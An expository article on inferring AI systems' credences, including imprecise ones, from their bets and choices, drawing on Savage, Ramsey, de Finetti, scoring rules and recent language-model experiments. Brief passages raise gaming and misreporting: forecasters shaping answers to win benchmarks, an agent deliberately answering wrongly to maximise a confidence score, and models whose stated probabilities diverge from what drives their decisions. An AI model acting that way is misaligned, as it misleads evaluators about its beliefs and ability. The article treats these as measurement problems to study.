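# Inferring an AI system's credences and imprecise beliefs from its bets and choices

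## Beliefs, bets and choices made by an AI system

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5 thinks rain is as likely as no rain, and a credence of 1 is certainty. Since the 1920s, philosophers, statisticians and economists have developed ways to infer an agent's credences from its actions, chiefly which bets it takes at which prices. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied these methods to large language models, AI systems that generate text in response to text. A language model will state a probability if asked, but its decisions, such as whether to order a test for a patient, may not be consistent with that probability.

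Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) imagines a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. The two states of the world are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. The cook can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the five good eggs if it is rotten. Savage therefore defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and an event as a set of states. A gamble is an act whose consequences are payoffs, so the amount the agent receives depends on which state is true.

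Loosely speaking, an agent prefers one act to another if it would choose the first when it had to pick between them. The utility of a consequence is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the agent's credence in each state. Suppose the cook must break the egg into either the bowl or a saucer, values a six-egg omelet at 10, a five-egg omelet at 8 and no omelet at 0, and subtracts 1 for having to wash a saucer. If the cook's credence that the egg is good is c, using the bowl has an expected utility of 10c and using the saucer has 9c + 7(1 − c). The bowl has the higher expected utility only when c is above 0.875. An observer who knew these utilities, knew that the cook maximises expected utility, and saw the cook break the egg into the bowl could conclude that the cook's credence was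 at least 0.875.

### Reading a credence off a bet

Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) proposed that an agent's credences can be inferred from the odds it will accept. A ticket that pays 1 if an event E happens and nothing otherwise is worth c to an agent that has credence c in E and values every unit of payoff equally. Buying the ticket at price p gives that agent an expected gain of c − p. An AI system that buys the ticket at 0.60 and refuses it at 0.65 therefore behaves as if its credence in E were between 0.60 and 0.65. Offering the ticket at prices in between would narrow this range.

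De Finetti does not let the agent refuse to bet. The agent must name one price for a bet on an event, and an opponent then decides whether the agent buys or sells at that price. If the price differs from the agent's credence, the opponent can make the agent buy for more, or sell for less, than it thinks the bet is worth. The agent's credence is therefore the price it would accept on either side. If its prices on several events are inconsistent with each other, the agent is also exposed to a sure loss, a set of trades that loses money whatever happens.

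Ramsey thought the betting method was basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people like or dislike betting itself. He proposed measuring value first. The observer finds a claim whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, and two prizes, one better than the other. If the agent is indifferent between getting the better prize when the claim is true and the worse when it is false, and getting the worse when it is true and the better when it is false, its credence in the claim must be one half. The observer can then use this claim to measure utility. If the agent values a third prize the same as an even chance of the better and the worse, that prize's utility is exactly halfway between theirs, and repeating this step fills in a scale. The observer then looks for a sure prize that the agent finds as good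 as a gamble that pays the better prize if E is true and the worse if E is false. If the better prize has utility 1 and the worse 0, the utility of that sure prize is the agent's credence in E.

In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of his own theory and instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This later reading suits work on machines, because an observer can ask whether a system's choices fit some credence without deciding whether the system has beliefs in any fuller sense. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, applies this approach to language models and judges their choices against expected utility maximisation without assuming that any particular computation produces them.

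### Belief and value in one choice

The inference from the ticket assumed that every unit of payoff is worth the same to the system. Without that assumption, the same two choices can imply different credences. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit, and the utility of holding x units is the square root of x, so that a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. Buying at 0.60 leaves the system with 1.40 units if E happens and 0.40 if it does not, which is worth doing only if its credence in E is at least about 0.67. Refusing at 0.65 implies a credence of at most about 0.72. The estimate is now 0.67–0.72, which does not overlap with the original range of 0.60–0.65.

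The event can also change what a payoff is worth. A farmer might have a credence of one half in a drought and value money twice as much in a drought as in a wet year. This farmer will pay up to two thirds for a ticket that pays 1 if the drought comes. A farmer who has a credence of two thirds and values money equally in both cases will pay up to the same amount. Further bets on the drought can't distinguish the two farmers, because expected utility multiplies credence by utility in each state, so a higher value of one can always offset a lower value of the other.

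The central difficulty is that a choice depends on both belief and value, so an observer can infer belief only by assuming something about value. Savage derived both from axioms about preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived utility, but they took objective probabilities for granted (*On rereading Savage*, 2021). In Savage's system, an agent considers A more probable than B if it would rather bet on A than on B for the same prize. One axiom requires this ranking to stay the same whatever the prize, and further axioms turn the ranking into numerical probabilities. In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter derivation, which Bastianello and Vergopoulos reconstruct in *About Subjective Probability* (2023). Anscombe and Aumann use lotteries with known chances, such as a roulette wheel, to measure an agent's probabilities for events without known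 chances, such as the outcome of a horse race. The agent's probability that a horse wins is its matching probability, the known chance of a prize that it finds exactly as good as receiving the same prize if the horse wins. If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, exactly one probability distribution fits them, along with a utility scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

That uniqueness holds only among descriptions of the agent in which a payoff has the same utility in every state. Both farmers can satisfy the axioms, and the theorem assigns both of them a probability of two thirds, which is wrong for the first. The classical derivations also require the agent to maximise expected utility. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992) traces this requirement to their use of the independence axiom or Savage's "sure-thing principle" (roughly, that whatever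 two options have in common should not affect the choice between them), and aims to separate belief from attitudes to risk under weaker assumptions.

Experimenters who work with people can usually assume that a subject prefers more money to less. For a language model, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, consider any specific utility function a strong assumption that is hard to justify, so they leave the function largely unspecified. Their framework lets utility depend on the action and the true state, but not on the case description that the model reads. Without this restriction, an observer could always invent a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the model did in each case and 0 to everything else, and any behaviour would count as rational even with no beliefs behind it.

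Helzner found the same problem in statistical estimation. When an agent faces only gambles on uncertain events, we can estimate fairly precisely how closely its choices follow expected utility, but our estimates of its beliefs and utilities stay vague because a shift in one offsets a shift in the other. Anscombe and Aumann's approach suggests adding choices among lotteries with known chances. The agent's own beliefs play no part in these choices, so in principle they determine its utilities. In Helzner's simulations, however, including them while keeping the total number of choices the same reduced the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 per cent. Another design might do better, but a theorem that separates beliefs from utilities in principle doesn't guarantee that a few hundred choices are enough to separate them in practice.

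### Beliefs that are not a single number

Every agent discussed so far has had one credence per event. An agent might be asked about a coin known to be fair and a bent piece of metal with an unfamiliar shape and one side marked. If pressed for a number, it might give 0.5 for the coin landing heads and 0.5 for the metal landing marked side up. The evidence favours 0.5 over 0.4 or 0.6 for the coin, but hardly anything does for the metal, and an agent might reasonably decline to bet on either side of the metal at even odds.

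Decision theorists represent imprecise beliefs by a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses the example of a coin about which the agent knows only that the chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The lower probability of heads is then 0.28 and the upper probability is 0.70. The agent will pay at most 0.28 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, will sell the ticket for no less than 0.70, and will neither buy nor sell at prices in between. A single credence is the special case in which the set has one member. Under complete ignorance, the set contains every distribution, so the agent will pay nothing for the ticket and will not sell it for less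 than 1.

A refusal to buy shows less about a system's beliefs if they may be imprecise. The system that bought at 0.60 and refused at 0.65 may hold a range of probabilities rather than a single credence between those prices. In that case, the refusal shows only that its lower probability is no higher than 0.65, and its upper probability might be 0.9. To find out, an observer must also offer to buy the ticket from the system at 0.65. A system with a single credence below 0.65 would sell, whereas one with a wide range might refuse. An observer can't detect this difference under de Finetti's rule that the agent must trade both ways at one price. Savage's theory has the same problem because it treats two acts as equally good whenever the agent prefers neither, and so doesn't distinguish indifference from having no ranking.

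### What counts as a choice by a language model

A language model makes a choice by producing text. The experimenter writes a prompt that describes the options and records which one the model's answer names. The answer is partly random because a program draws each word or word fragment using probabilities the model computes, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how widely the draws vary. The same prompt can therefore yield "buy" on one run and "refuse" on the next. An observer can estimate the choice probability of an option by running the prompt repeatedly and independently and calculating the share of answers that pick it.

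A common way to connect this share with belief, and the one Helzner uses, is to assume that the share rises smoothly with expected utility. If each unit of payoff counts as one unit of utility, the probability of buying the ticket at price p is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(c − p))), where c is the credence and α measures how sensitive the choices are to expected utility. At α = 0, the model buys half the time at any price. As α grows, it gets closer to always buying below c and never buying above it. With c = 0.62 and α = 20, it buys at 0.60 in about 60% of runs and at 0.65 in about 35%, so one purchase at 0.60 and one refusal at 0.65 would be weak evidence about its credence.

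The stakes are usually hypothetical. A prompt can announce a prize, but the model does not receive it, and Yamin and colleagues doubt that an experimenter can credibly give a model incentives in a simulation. However, experiments on models can avoid a problem that arises with people, whose later actions may change because they were first asked for a probability. Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, so neither answer can influence the other.

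A model's stated probability is simpler to obtain than one inferred from its choices, but it may be "disconnected from any other output or decision the model might make", as Yamin and colleagues put it. They suggest that fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour) might lead a model to report distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions. In their medical example, an AI agent that fails to ask a patient a follow-up question may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating the question as a burden on the patient. A developer would fix these faults differently, and the stated probability helps to tell them apart only if it is related to what the agent did. Savage had a similar worry about people. He insisted that decisions between acts should settle what a person prefers, and found it "especially objectionable" to rely on introspection.

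Choices deserve some of the same suspicion. A model's reply to an imaginary bet is also just text, and it could be as unrelated to the model's behavior elsewhere as any stated probability. The more closely a choice resembles decisions the model makes in use, such as whether to test a patient or ask a question, the better evidence it is. Choosing whether to buy a made-up ticket priced at 0.60 doesn't resemble those decisions very closely.

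## Finding a single credence from choices among gambles

Several procedures infer a single credence from a system's choices among gambles. They differ in what the observer must assume about how the system values payoffs and in how many questions they require. All of them assume that the system has a single credence. If it has a range of credences, the observer needs separate buying and selling prices, which the next section covers.

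### The price of a ticket

The obvious procedure uses the ticket price from the previous section. The observer asks the system, directly or through a series of offers, what sure amount it values the same as a ticket that pays 100 if event E happens. The observer then divides that amount by 100 to estimate the system's credence in E.

Risk aversion badly distorts this reading. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in E, owns nothing else, and has a utility equal to the square root of its money. The ticket's expected utility is 0.6 × √100 + 0.4 × √0 = 6. A sure 36 also has a utility of 6, so the agent is indifferent at 36 and the observer reads off 0.36. A ticket on E not happening has an expected utility of 4 and is worth a sure 16. The two readings, 0.36 and 0.16, add up to 0.52 instead of 1. An observer with both readings would know that something was wrong, but not that risk aversion was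 the cause, because an agent with imprecise beliefs also puts low prices on both tickets.

The distortion shrinks when the prize is small compared with what the agent already owns. If the same agent starts with 10,000, it is indifferent at about 59.94, and the reading is almost exactly right. People who bet small sums are often close to this case, but it's much less clear that a language model has any wealth. A prompt can state a starting balance, but the observer then has to assume that the model takes it into account. The other remedy, Ramsey's, is to measure the utility function first and undo its effect, which here means taking the square root of 0.36. The resulting credence is only as reliable as the measured utilities, which remained quite vague in Helzner's simulations.

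In some experiments, a language model simply accepts or declines a bet at a fixed price. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds each question from a threshold, the credence at which an agent with linear utility would be indifferent between accepting and declining. The sure amount is always 100, and the amount that depends on the event is 100 divided by the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the model might decide whether to stake 100 to win 300 on top of the stake, or whether to pay a premium of 100 for insurance that pays 400. Accepting implies a credence above 0.25 in both cases, so the observer can also see whether the wording changes the answer.

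Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, state the utilities in the prompt. The model is given records of past cases, each with a positive or negative outcome, and must choose whether to label a new case positive or negative. Each kind of wrong label has a penalty, and the two penalties always add up to 10. If the penalty is 6 for a wrong positive and 4 for a wrong negative, the positive label has the lower expected penalty only when the credence in a positive outcome is above 0.6. Nine pairs of penalties set this threshold at each tenth from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that chooses the positive label when the threshold is 0.6 or lower, and the negative label when it is 0.7 or higher, has a credence between 0.6 and 0.7.

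Models don't always give answers with a single switching point. GPT-5.5 did so in every case with a medium amount of reasoning (text generated before the answer), and in 82–90% of cases with reasoning turned off, depending on how many features each record had. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 71% of cases when the records had no features and 45% when they had five. If a model answers positive at 0.3, negative at 0.4 and positive again at 0.5, no single credence fits its answers unless we allow for noise.

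Earlier language models had trouble recognising a good bet at all. Tang and Kejriwal (2022), in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, gave multiple-choice bets to BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird, four language models then in wide use. The models chose well only after further training on bet questions with the same structure. Changing the structure lowered their performance by more than 25% on average, though it stayed well above chance. A bet placed by such a model is poor evidence of a credence, because the model may have failed to work out which option was better. Sun and colleagues checked for this failure in GPT-5.5 by stating the probability in the prompt. The model reliably chose the action with the lower expected cost with medium reasoning, and did so in 87–90% of cases without reasoning.

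### Matching a known chance

Anscombe and Aumann's matching probability removes the need to know the utility function. The observer offers 100 if E happens, or 100 with a known chance r, say from a spinning wheel. For an agent with credence c and utility function u, the bet on E is worth c·u(100) + (1 − c)·u(0) and the wheel is worth r·u(100) + (1 − r)·u(0). The difference between them is

(c − r) × (u(100) − u(0)).

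So long as the agent prefers 100 to nothing, it takes the bet on E when c is greater than r and the wheel when c is smaller. The shape of its utility function doesn't matter because both options pay either 0 or 100. The square-root agent, which looked as if it had a credence of 0.36, is indifferent at r = 0.6. The method also works for an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, provided it always prefers a higher chance of the prize and treats its credence in E like a known chance.

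The observer can find the matching probability by bisection, halving the remaining interval with each question. Suppose the system picks E when r is 0.5, the wheel when r is 0.75, E at 0.625 and the wheel at 0.6875. After these four questions, its credence lies between 0.625 and 0.6875, an interval of width 0.0625. After seven questions, the interval would be narrower than 0.01.

Bisection always ends in a narrow interval, even for a system that answers at random, and a mistaken answer to the first question confines every later question to the wrong half of the range. The nine fixed thresholds that Sun and colleagues use are less efficient, but asking about all of them can show that a model has no switching point. A sensible compromise is to bisect first and then repeat a few questions on either side of the resulting interval.

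The other weak point is the assumption about known chances. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known chances over bets with unknown ones. An agent with this preference will accept a wheel in place of a bet on E even if the wheel's chance of winning is somewhat below its credence in E. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6 in E and 0.4 in not-E might match them to wheels with chances of 0.55 and 0.35. Asking about both E and not-E would show that the matched chances add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but not why.

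Matching also works for claims about the agent's own answers. In a laboratory experiment reported in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025), people saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, for a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, and estimated the probability that a randomly chosen square was white. They then chose between winning $3 if their estimate was within three percentage points of the truth and a known chance of winning $3. The known chance at which a person switched between the two options is that person's credence that the estimate was accurate. An observer could offer a language model the same choice about an answer it has just given.

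### One report in place of many choices

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced a mechanism that replaces a series of choices with a single report. In the version for probabilities, the agent reports a number r, and the experimenter draws a number x uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If x is below r, the agent receives the bet on E. If x is above r, the agent receives the same prize with probability x.

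An agent with credence c gets the bet on E with probability r and then wins with probability c, which contributes rc. For the other draws, its chance of winning is x, and adding these up from r to 1 contributes (1 − r²)/2. The total chance of winning is therefore

(1 − r²)/2 + rc.

The slope of this expression with respect to r is c − r, which is positive when the report is below the credence and negative when it is above, so the agent does best by reporting r = c. A report that is too high would make the agent accept the bet on E when the wheel was better, and one that is too low would make it take the wheel when the bet was better.

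However, an agent with credence c that reports r lowers its chance of winning by only (r − c)²/2. If its credence is 0.6 and it reports 0.5, its chance falls from 0.68 to 0.675. An agent that finds it tedious to work out its exact credence therefore has little reason to try.

People also find the mechanism hard to understand. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice* recommends presenting it as a list. Each row offers a choice between the bet on E and a known chance of winning, the chance rises from row to row, and the experimenter pays out on one row picked at random. An agent that never chooses a dominated gamble then does best by answering every row honestly. The argument needs to assume expected utility only if the agent also treats the random row and the gamble in it as one combined lottery. The format appears to matter in practice. Holt and Smith, in *Belief Elicitation with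 a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, compared a two-stage menu of lottery choices with Becker-DeGroot-Marschak pricing and with a quadratic scoring rule. The menu produced more correct answers and smaller average errors.

In an earlier experiment, Holt and Smith showed people a sample of coloured balls and used the mechanism to get their probability that the sample came from cage A rather than cage B. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) repeated this task with several versions of ChatGPT. It measured efficiency, the chance of picking the right cage as a share of the best achievable chance. GPT-3.5 was 21.9% less efficient than the human subjects, GPT-4 was about level with them, and GPT-4o was 3.5% more efficient. These results show fast improvement at calculating probabilities, but they provide little evidence about whether the mechanism drew out an honest report, since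 a model that had calculated the right answer might also have given it if simply asked.

#### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays an agent based on the probability it reports for an event and whether the event happens. The rule is proper if reporting its credence maximizes the agent's expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950. In the version given in *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020), the agent reports r and receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. A report of 0.7 therefore earns 0.91 or 0.51, and a report of 0.8 earns 0.96 or 0.36. Raising the report from 0.7 to 0.8 gains 0.05 if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it does not, so it increases the expected payment only if the agent's credence is above 0.75.

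For an agent with credence c, the expected payment is

c(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − c)(1 − r²) = 1 − c + 2cr − r².

The expected quadratic score has slope 2(c − r), so the best report is again r = c. This expected score equals twice the winning chance under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, minus c, which the report can't change. Sun and colleagues use a related identity, in which the quadratic score is equivalent to an average over bets at every threshold from 0 to 1. Reporting 0.6 amounts to accepting every bet with a threshold below 0.6 and refusing the rest.

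If the payments are in money, risk aversion again distorts the reports. An agent with square-root utility and no other wealth will report about 0.58 when its credence is 0.6, and about 0.74 when its credence is 0.8, because reports nearer one half make the two payments more equal. These errors are far smaller than the error in the ticket price, but they grow with the agent's confidence. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes a general way to get honest reports from agents whose attitudes to risk are unknown. The experimenter converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so a score of 0.91 gives a 91% chance. Since the agent either wins the prize or gets nothing, the shape of its utility function doesn't affect its report, just as in matching.

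A proper rule also works only if the agent wants a high expected score. An agent that instead wants to finish first among many forecasters should take risks that the others don't take, or risks that pay off together across related questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who shaped his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Models could learn to do the same when developers keep whichever one tops a benchmark, although it is unclear whether current models have.

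Both the mechanism and the scoring rule raise a further doubt when used with a language model, because the experimenter pays nothing and the model outputs a number between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues state the quadratic rule in their prompt, add that reporting the true subjective probability gives the highest expected score, and then ask for that probability. Without this preamble, the same number would be a stated probability, and it's hard to see why the preamble should make it a bet. A choice between E and a wheel at least requires the model to compare two options.

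### The size of a stake

An agent that may choose how much to bet reveals more than one that can only accept or refuse. Suppose it can stake any fraction f of its wealth at even odds, winning f if it is right and losing f if it is wrong. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth and its credence that it is right is c, it maximises

c·log(1 + f) + (1 − c)·log(1 − f).

The maximum is where c/(1 + f) = (1 − c)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2c − 1. This is the Kelly fraction at even odds. An agent with a credence of 0.6 stakes a fifth of its wealth, so an observer who sees that stake can infer the credence.

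The calculation depends on the agent having logarithmic utility. An agent with linear utility stakes everything as soon as its credence passes one half, so its stake is the same at 0.51 and 0.99. An agent with square-root utility and a credence of 0.6 stakes about 38% of its wealth. An observer who assumed logarithmic utility would infer a credence of 0.69 from that stake. Without knowing the utility function, an observer may still be able to rank an agent's credences, since a larger stake suggests more confidence, but can't calculate them.

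In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) ran a pilot in which language models bet an invented currency on forecasts. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether each answer would be correct, given the question and a short description of the answering model. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the forecasters learned the results after each round. In the control condition, they gave only the prediction. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each forecaster completed three runs per condition, so each condition had 5,400 predictions in total.

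Betting made little difference to accuracy. The forecasters were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, a gap with a p-value of .089, which misses the conventional cut-off of .05. But the size of the stake did track accuracy:

| Stake (coins) | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

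Todasco concludes that stakes provide a confidence signal that a yes-or-no answer lacks. That seems right as a claim about ranking, but the models could afford larger bets in later rounds, when they were also better forecasters. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, while accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last. Some of the relationship in the table may therefore come from the round in which a bet was placed and not from the model's confidence in that forecast.

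Kelly's formula can't recover credences from these stakes. The largest permitted bet was a tenth of the starting bankroll, which is the Kelly stake for a credence of only 0.55, and 150 simultaneous bets had to share the bankroll in each round. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round. Kelly's formula would imply credences close to 0.5 for all 150 predictions, yet 70% of them were correct. Qwen was presumably keeping its bets small until the first results came in, which is a reasonable strategy but makes the stakes uninformative about its credences.

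The pilot was also small, with nine runs per condition and only one kind of question. Todasco ran it by hand through web interfaces and made little effort to convince the models that the coins mattered. In three runs, a model's stakes added up to slightly more than its bankroll.

### Prizes worth more in one state than another

Every procedure so far has assumed that a prize is worth the same whether or not E happens. The farmer who valued money more in a drought showed how this assumption can fail for a ticket price. Matching probabilities do not repair it. Let a prize be worth v₁ if E happens and v₀ if it does not. The bet on E is then worth c·v₁, and a known chance r is worth r(c·v₁ + (1 − c)·v₀), so the agent is indifferent when

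r = c·v₁ / (c·v₁ + (1 − c)·v₀).

This equals c only if v₁ and v₀ are the same. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and who has a credence of 0.1 that he will recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because he could share it. If it would be worth three times as much, her matching probability is 0.25. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and a quadratic rule paid in chances also elicit 0.25, and her ticket prices and stakes shift for the same reason.

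In an extreme case, the report reveals nothing about the person's credence. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) considers an employee who must estimate the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and will be rewarded for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so v₁ is zero and the best report is zero, whatever the employee believes. Experts on global catastrophes have the same incentive to report zero.

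As with the two farmers, more bets of the same kind won't identify the credence. An earlier version of Tsakas's paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), shows that any credence strictly between 0 and 1 can represent the same choices if the observer adjusts the utilities to match. To replace the true credence c with another number q, the observer multiplies utility in E by c/q and utility outside E by (1 − c)/(1 − q).

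Some theorists reply that the difference is harmless, because a credence calculated as if utility were the same in every state predicts the agent's choices among bets just as well. Tsakas answers that people want to know an agent's beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the expert's probability, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, a doctor who consults a language model about a diagnosis wants to use the model's probability. Savage called the problem serious when Robert Aumann raised it with him, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

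Tsakas reviews two proposals from 1999, one by Edi Karni and one by Karni with Jean-Yves Jaffray, whose estimates approach the true credence as the monetary prizes grow without limit. If the value of being in each state is bounded, a large enough prize outweighs it. Such prizes are ruinously expensive to offer people unless they are hypothetical. Prizes for a language model are already hypothetical, but the model may not treat very large ones in the way the theory needs.

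Tsakas's own solution is to have the wife bet on which pill her husband took, instead of on whether he recovers. Suppose he has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and she knows this but doesn't know which he received. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she has no reason to care which pill he took. The observer can therefore elicit two conditional credences without distortion, such as 0.25 that he took the placebo if he recovers and 0.5625 that he took it if he does not. If s is her overall credence in recovery, then 0.25s + 0.5625(1 − s) must equal 0.5, the chance of a placebo she was told, so s = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the credence the observer wanted, that he recovers on the placebo, is 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1.

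The method needs an agent that handles conditional probabilities well, and small errors grow. If the wife reported 0.60 instead of 0.5625, the estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.14. For a language model, it is simpler to state the utilities in the prompt, as Sun and colleagues do. But this works only if the model adopts them, and Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Yamin and coauthors that models tend to revert to their own preferences.

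### Existing stakes, and bets that change the event

An agent may have a stake in the event before the observer offers it any bets. If the square-root agent has a credence of 0.6 in E and owns 100 that it will lose if E happens, a bet that pays 100 on E works as insurance, because it leaves the agent with 100 either way. The agent's matching probability then rises to about 0.78. It values an extra 100 more when it has lost everything, so the result is the same as if its utility depended on the state.

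Experimenters can create this problem by paying for several answers about one event. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites evidence that people paid both for a move in a game and for a stated belief about it sometimes use one to hedge the other. Paying for only one of the two, chosen at random, removes the reason to hedge. Asking a language model each question in a fresh conversation similarly keeps it from accumulating bets, although a prompt can still give it a role with a stake in the outcome.

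Pęski and Stewart are mainly concerned with bets that give the agent a reason to change the event it is betting on. For example, an agent might face a multiple-choice question on which its best answer has a 0.4 chance of being right and another answer is certainly wrong. It gets 0.5 points for a correct answer, plus a quadratic score for its reported probability of being correct. If it gives its best answer and reports honestly, its expected total is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.76 = 0.96. If it deliberately gives the wrong answer and reports 0, it gets 1. The expected quadratic score is highest when the agent is certain whether it will be right, and it can always be certain by failing on purpose.

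The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism avoids the problem when an agent reports its credence c that it is right, because an honest agent's chance of winning, (1 + c²)/2, rises with c. For some other questions, no payment scheme avoids it. In a test of several such questions, for example, an experimenter can't reward honest reports of the probability of scoring above a fixed cutoff without affecting how people take the test. Pęski and Stewart suggest asking for the agent's expected payoff instead. This matters for AI agents because the claims developers most want to ask about, such as whether a program will pass its tests, are often ones that the agent's own work makes true or false.

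An offer can also alter the belief it is meant to measure. A model offered 100 for a stake of 5 may take the odds as evidence that the event is unlikely and lower its credence. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* avoids this in its probability questions by presenting only the evidence and the event, with no actions or payoffs. A question about a bet has to state the terms, but the observer can vary them and check whether the inferred credence changes with them.

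### Assumptions and number of queries

The table lists what each procedure requires beyond a single credence and a prize of equal value in every state. The query counts are for one event and exclude repeats to average out noise.

| Procedure | Further assumptions | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | Utility is linear, or the observer knows its shape | 1 if the system names a price; 7 choices to get within 1% of the prize |
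| Matching probability | The system prefers a higher chance of the prize and treats known and unknown chances alike | 4 choices for a width of 0.0625; 7 for under 0.01 |
| Becker-DeGroot-Marschak | As for matching, and the system understands the random draw | 1 |
| Quadratic rule, paid in money | Utility is linear, and the system maximises its expected score | 1 |
| Quadratic rule, paid in chances | The system prefers a higher overall chance of the prize and treats known and unknown chances alike | 1 |
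| Stake at even odds | Utility is logarithmic, the observer knows the system's wealth, and no limit restricts the stake | 1 |

The procedures that take one query all rely on the system to find and report its own point of indifference. This may be acceptable for a capable model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many different answers, then tests how well one stated probability can replace them. For the best models, the single number achieved over 90% of the full estimate's performance in predicting the model's other answers, but it did significantly worse for weak models. Seven matching choices take little extra work and give a number that doesn't depend on the model's report of its own credence. They are most worthwhile for the models whose reports are least reliable, though those models are also the most likely to answer the seven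 questions inconsistently.

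## Finding a range of credence from buying and selling prices

The procedures in the previous section return one number even if the system's belief is a range. Finding a range requires both a buying price and a selling price. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley started from these prices instead of a credal set. He defined an event's lower probability as the highest price an agent will pay for a ticket on it, and its upper probability as the lowest price at which the agent will sell one.

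### Two prices for one ticket

Suppose the observer now offers to buy the ticket back from the system that bought it at 0.60 and refused it at 0.65. The system refuses to sell at 0.65 and 0.70 but agrees at 0.75. Its lower probability is therefore between 0.60 and 0.65, and its upper probability is between 0.70 and 0.75. A system with a single credence that made the same buying choices would have sold at 0.70. Bisection finds each end of the range to within 0.01 in seven choices.

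The system can sell a ticket it doesn't own by taking the price now and paying out 1 if the event happens. If it sells a ticket on E at 0.72, it gains 0.72 if E doesn't happen and loses 0.28 if E does, the same result as buying a ticket on not-E at 0.28. An observer can therefore ask only about buying. If the system pays at most 0.62 for a ticket on E and at most 0.28 for a ticket on not-E, its range for E is 0.62 to 0.72, and the gap can't come from the system responding differently to the words "buy" and "sell".

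Risk aversion can create a gap between buying and selling prices even when an agent has a single credence. The square-root agent in the previous section had a credence of 0.6, but its two ticket prices would give it a range of 0.36–0.84 under Walley's definition. The definition requires payoffs in units of utility, so Walley suggested paying in lottery tickets instead of money. A later section covers other causes of a gap.

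The idea of separate prices predates Walley's book. In 1961, the statistician Cedric Smith changed de Finetti's game so that the agent names one price for buying and another for selling. Leamer (1986), in *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective Probabilities*, borrowed the language of financial markets and proposed that researchers post both prices for bets on their papers' conclusions and trade with any subscriber who wants to. As a field progressed, the spreads would narrow and move towards 0 or 1. Leamer also posted his own prices for a bet that a journal would adopt the scheme by 1990, offering to buy at 0.00001 and sell at 0.02.

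### From tickets to gambles

Walley's definition works for any gamble, not just a ticket that pays 0 or 1. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price the agent will pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. If the agent has a credal set, these two prices are the gamble's smallest and largest expected payoffs across the distributions in the set.

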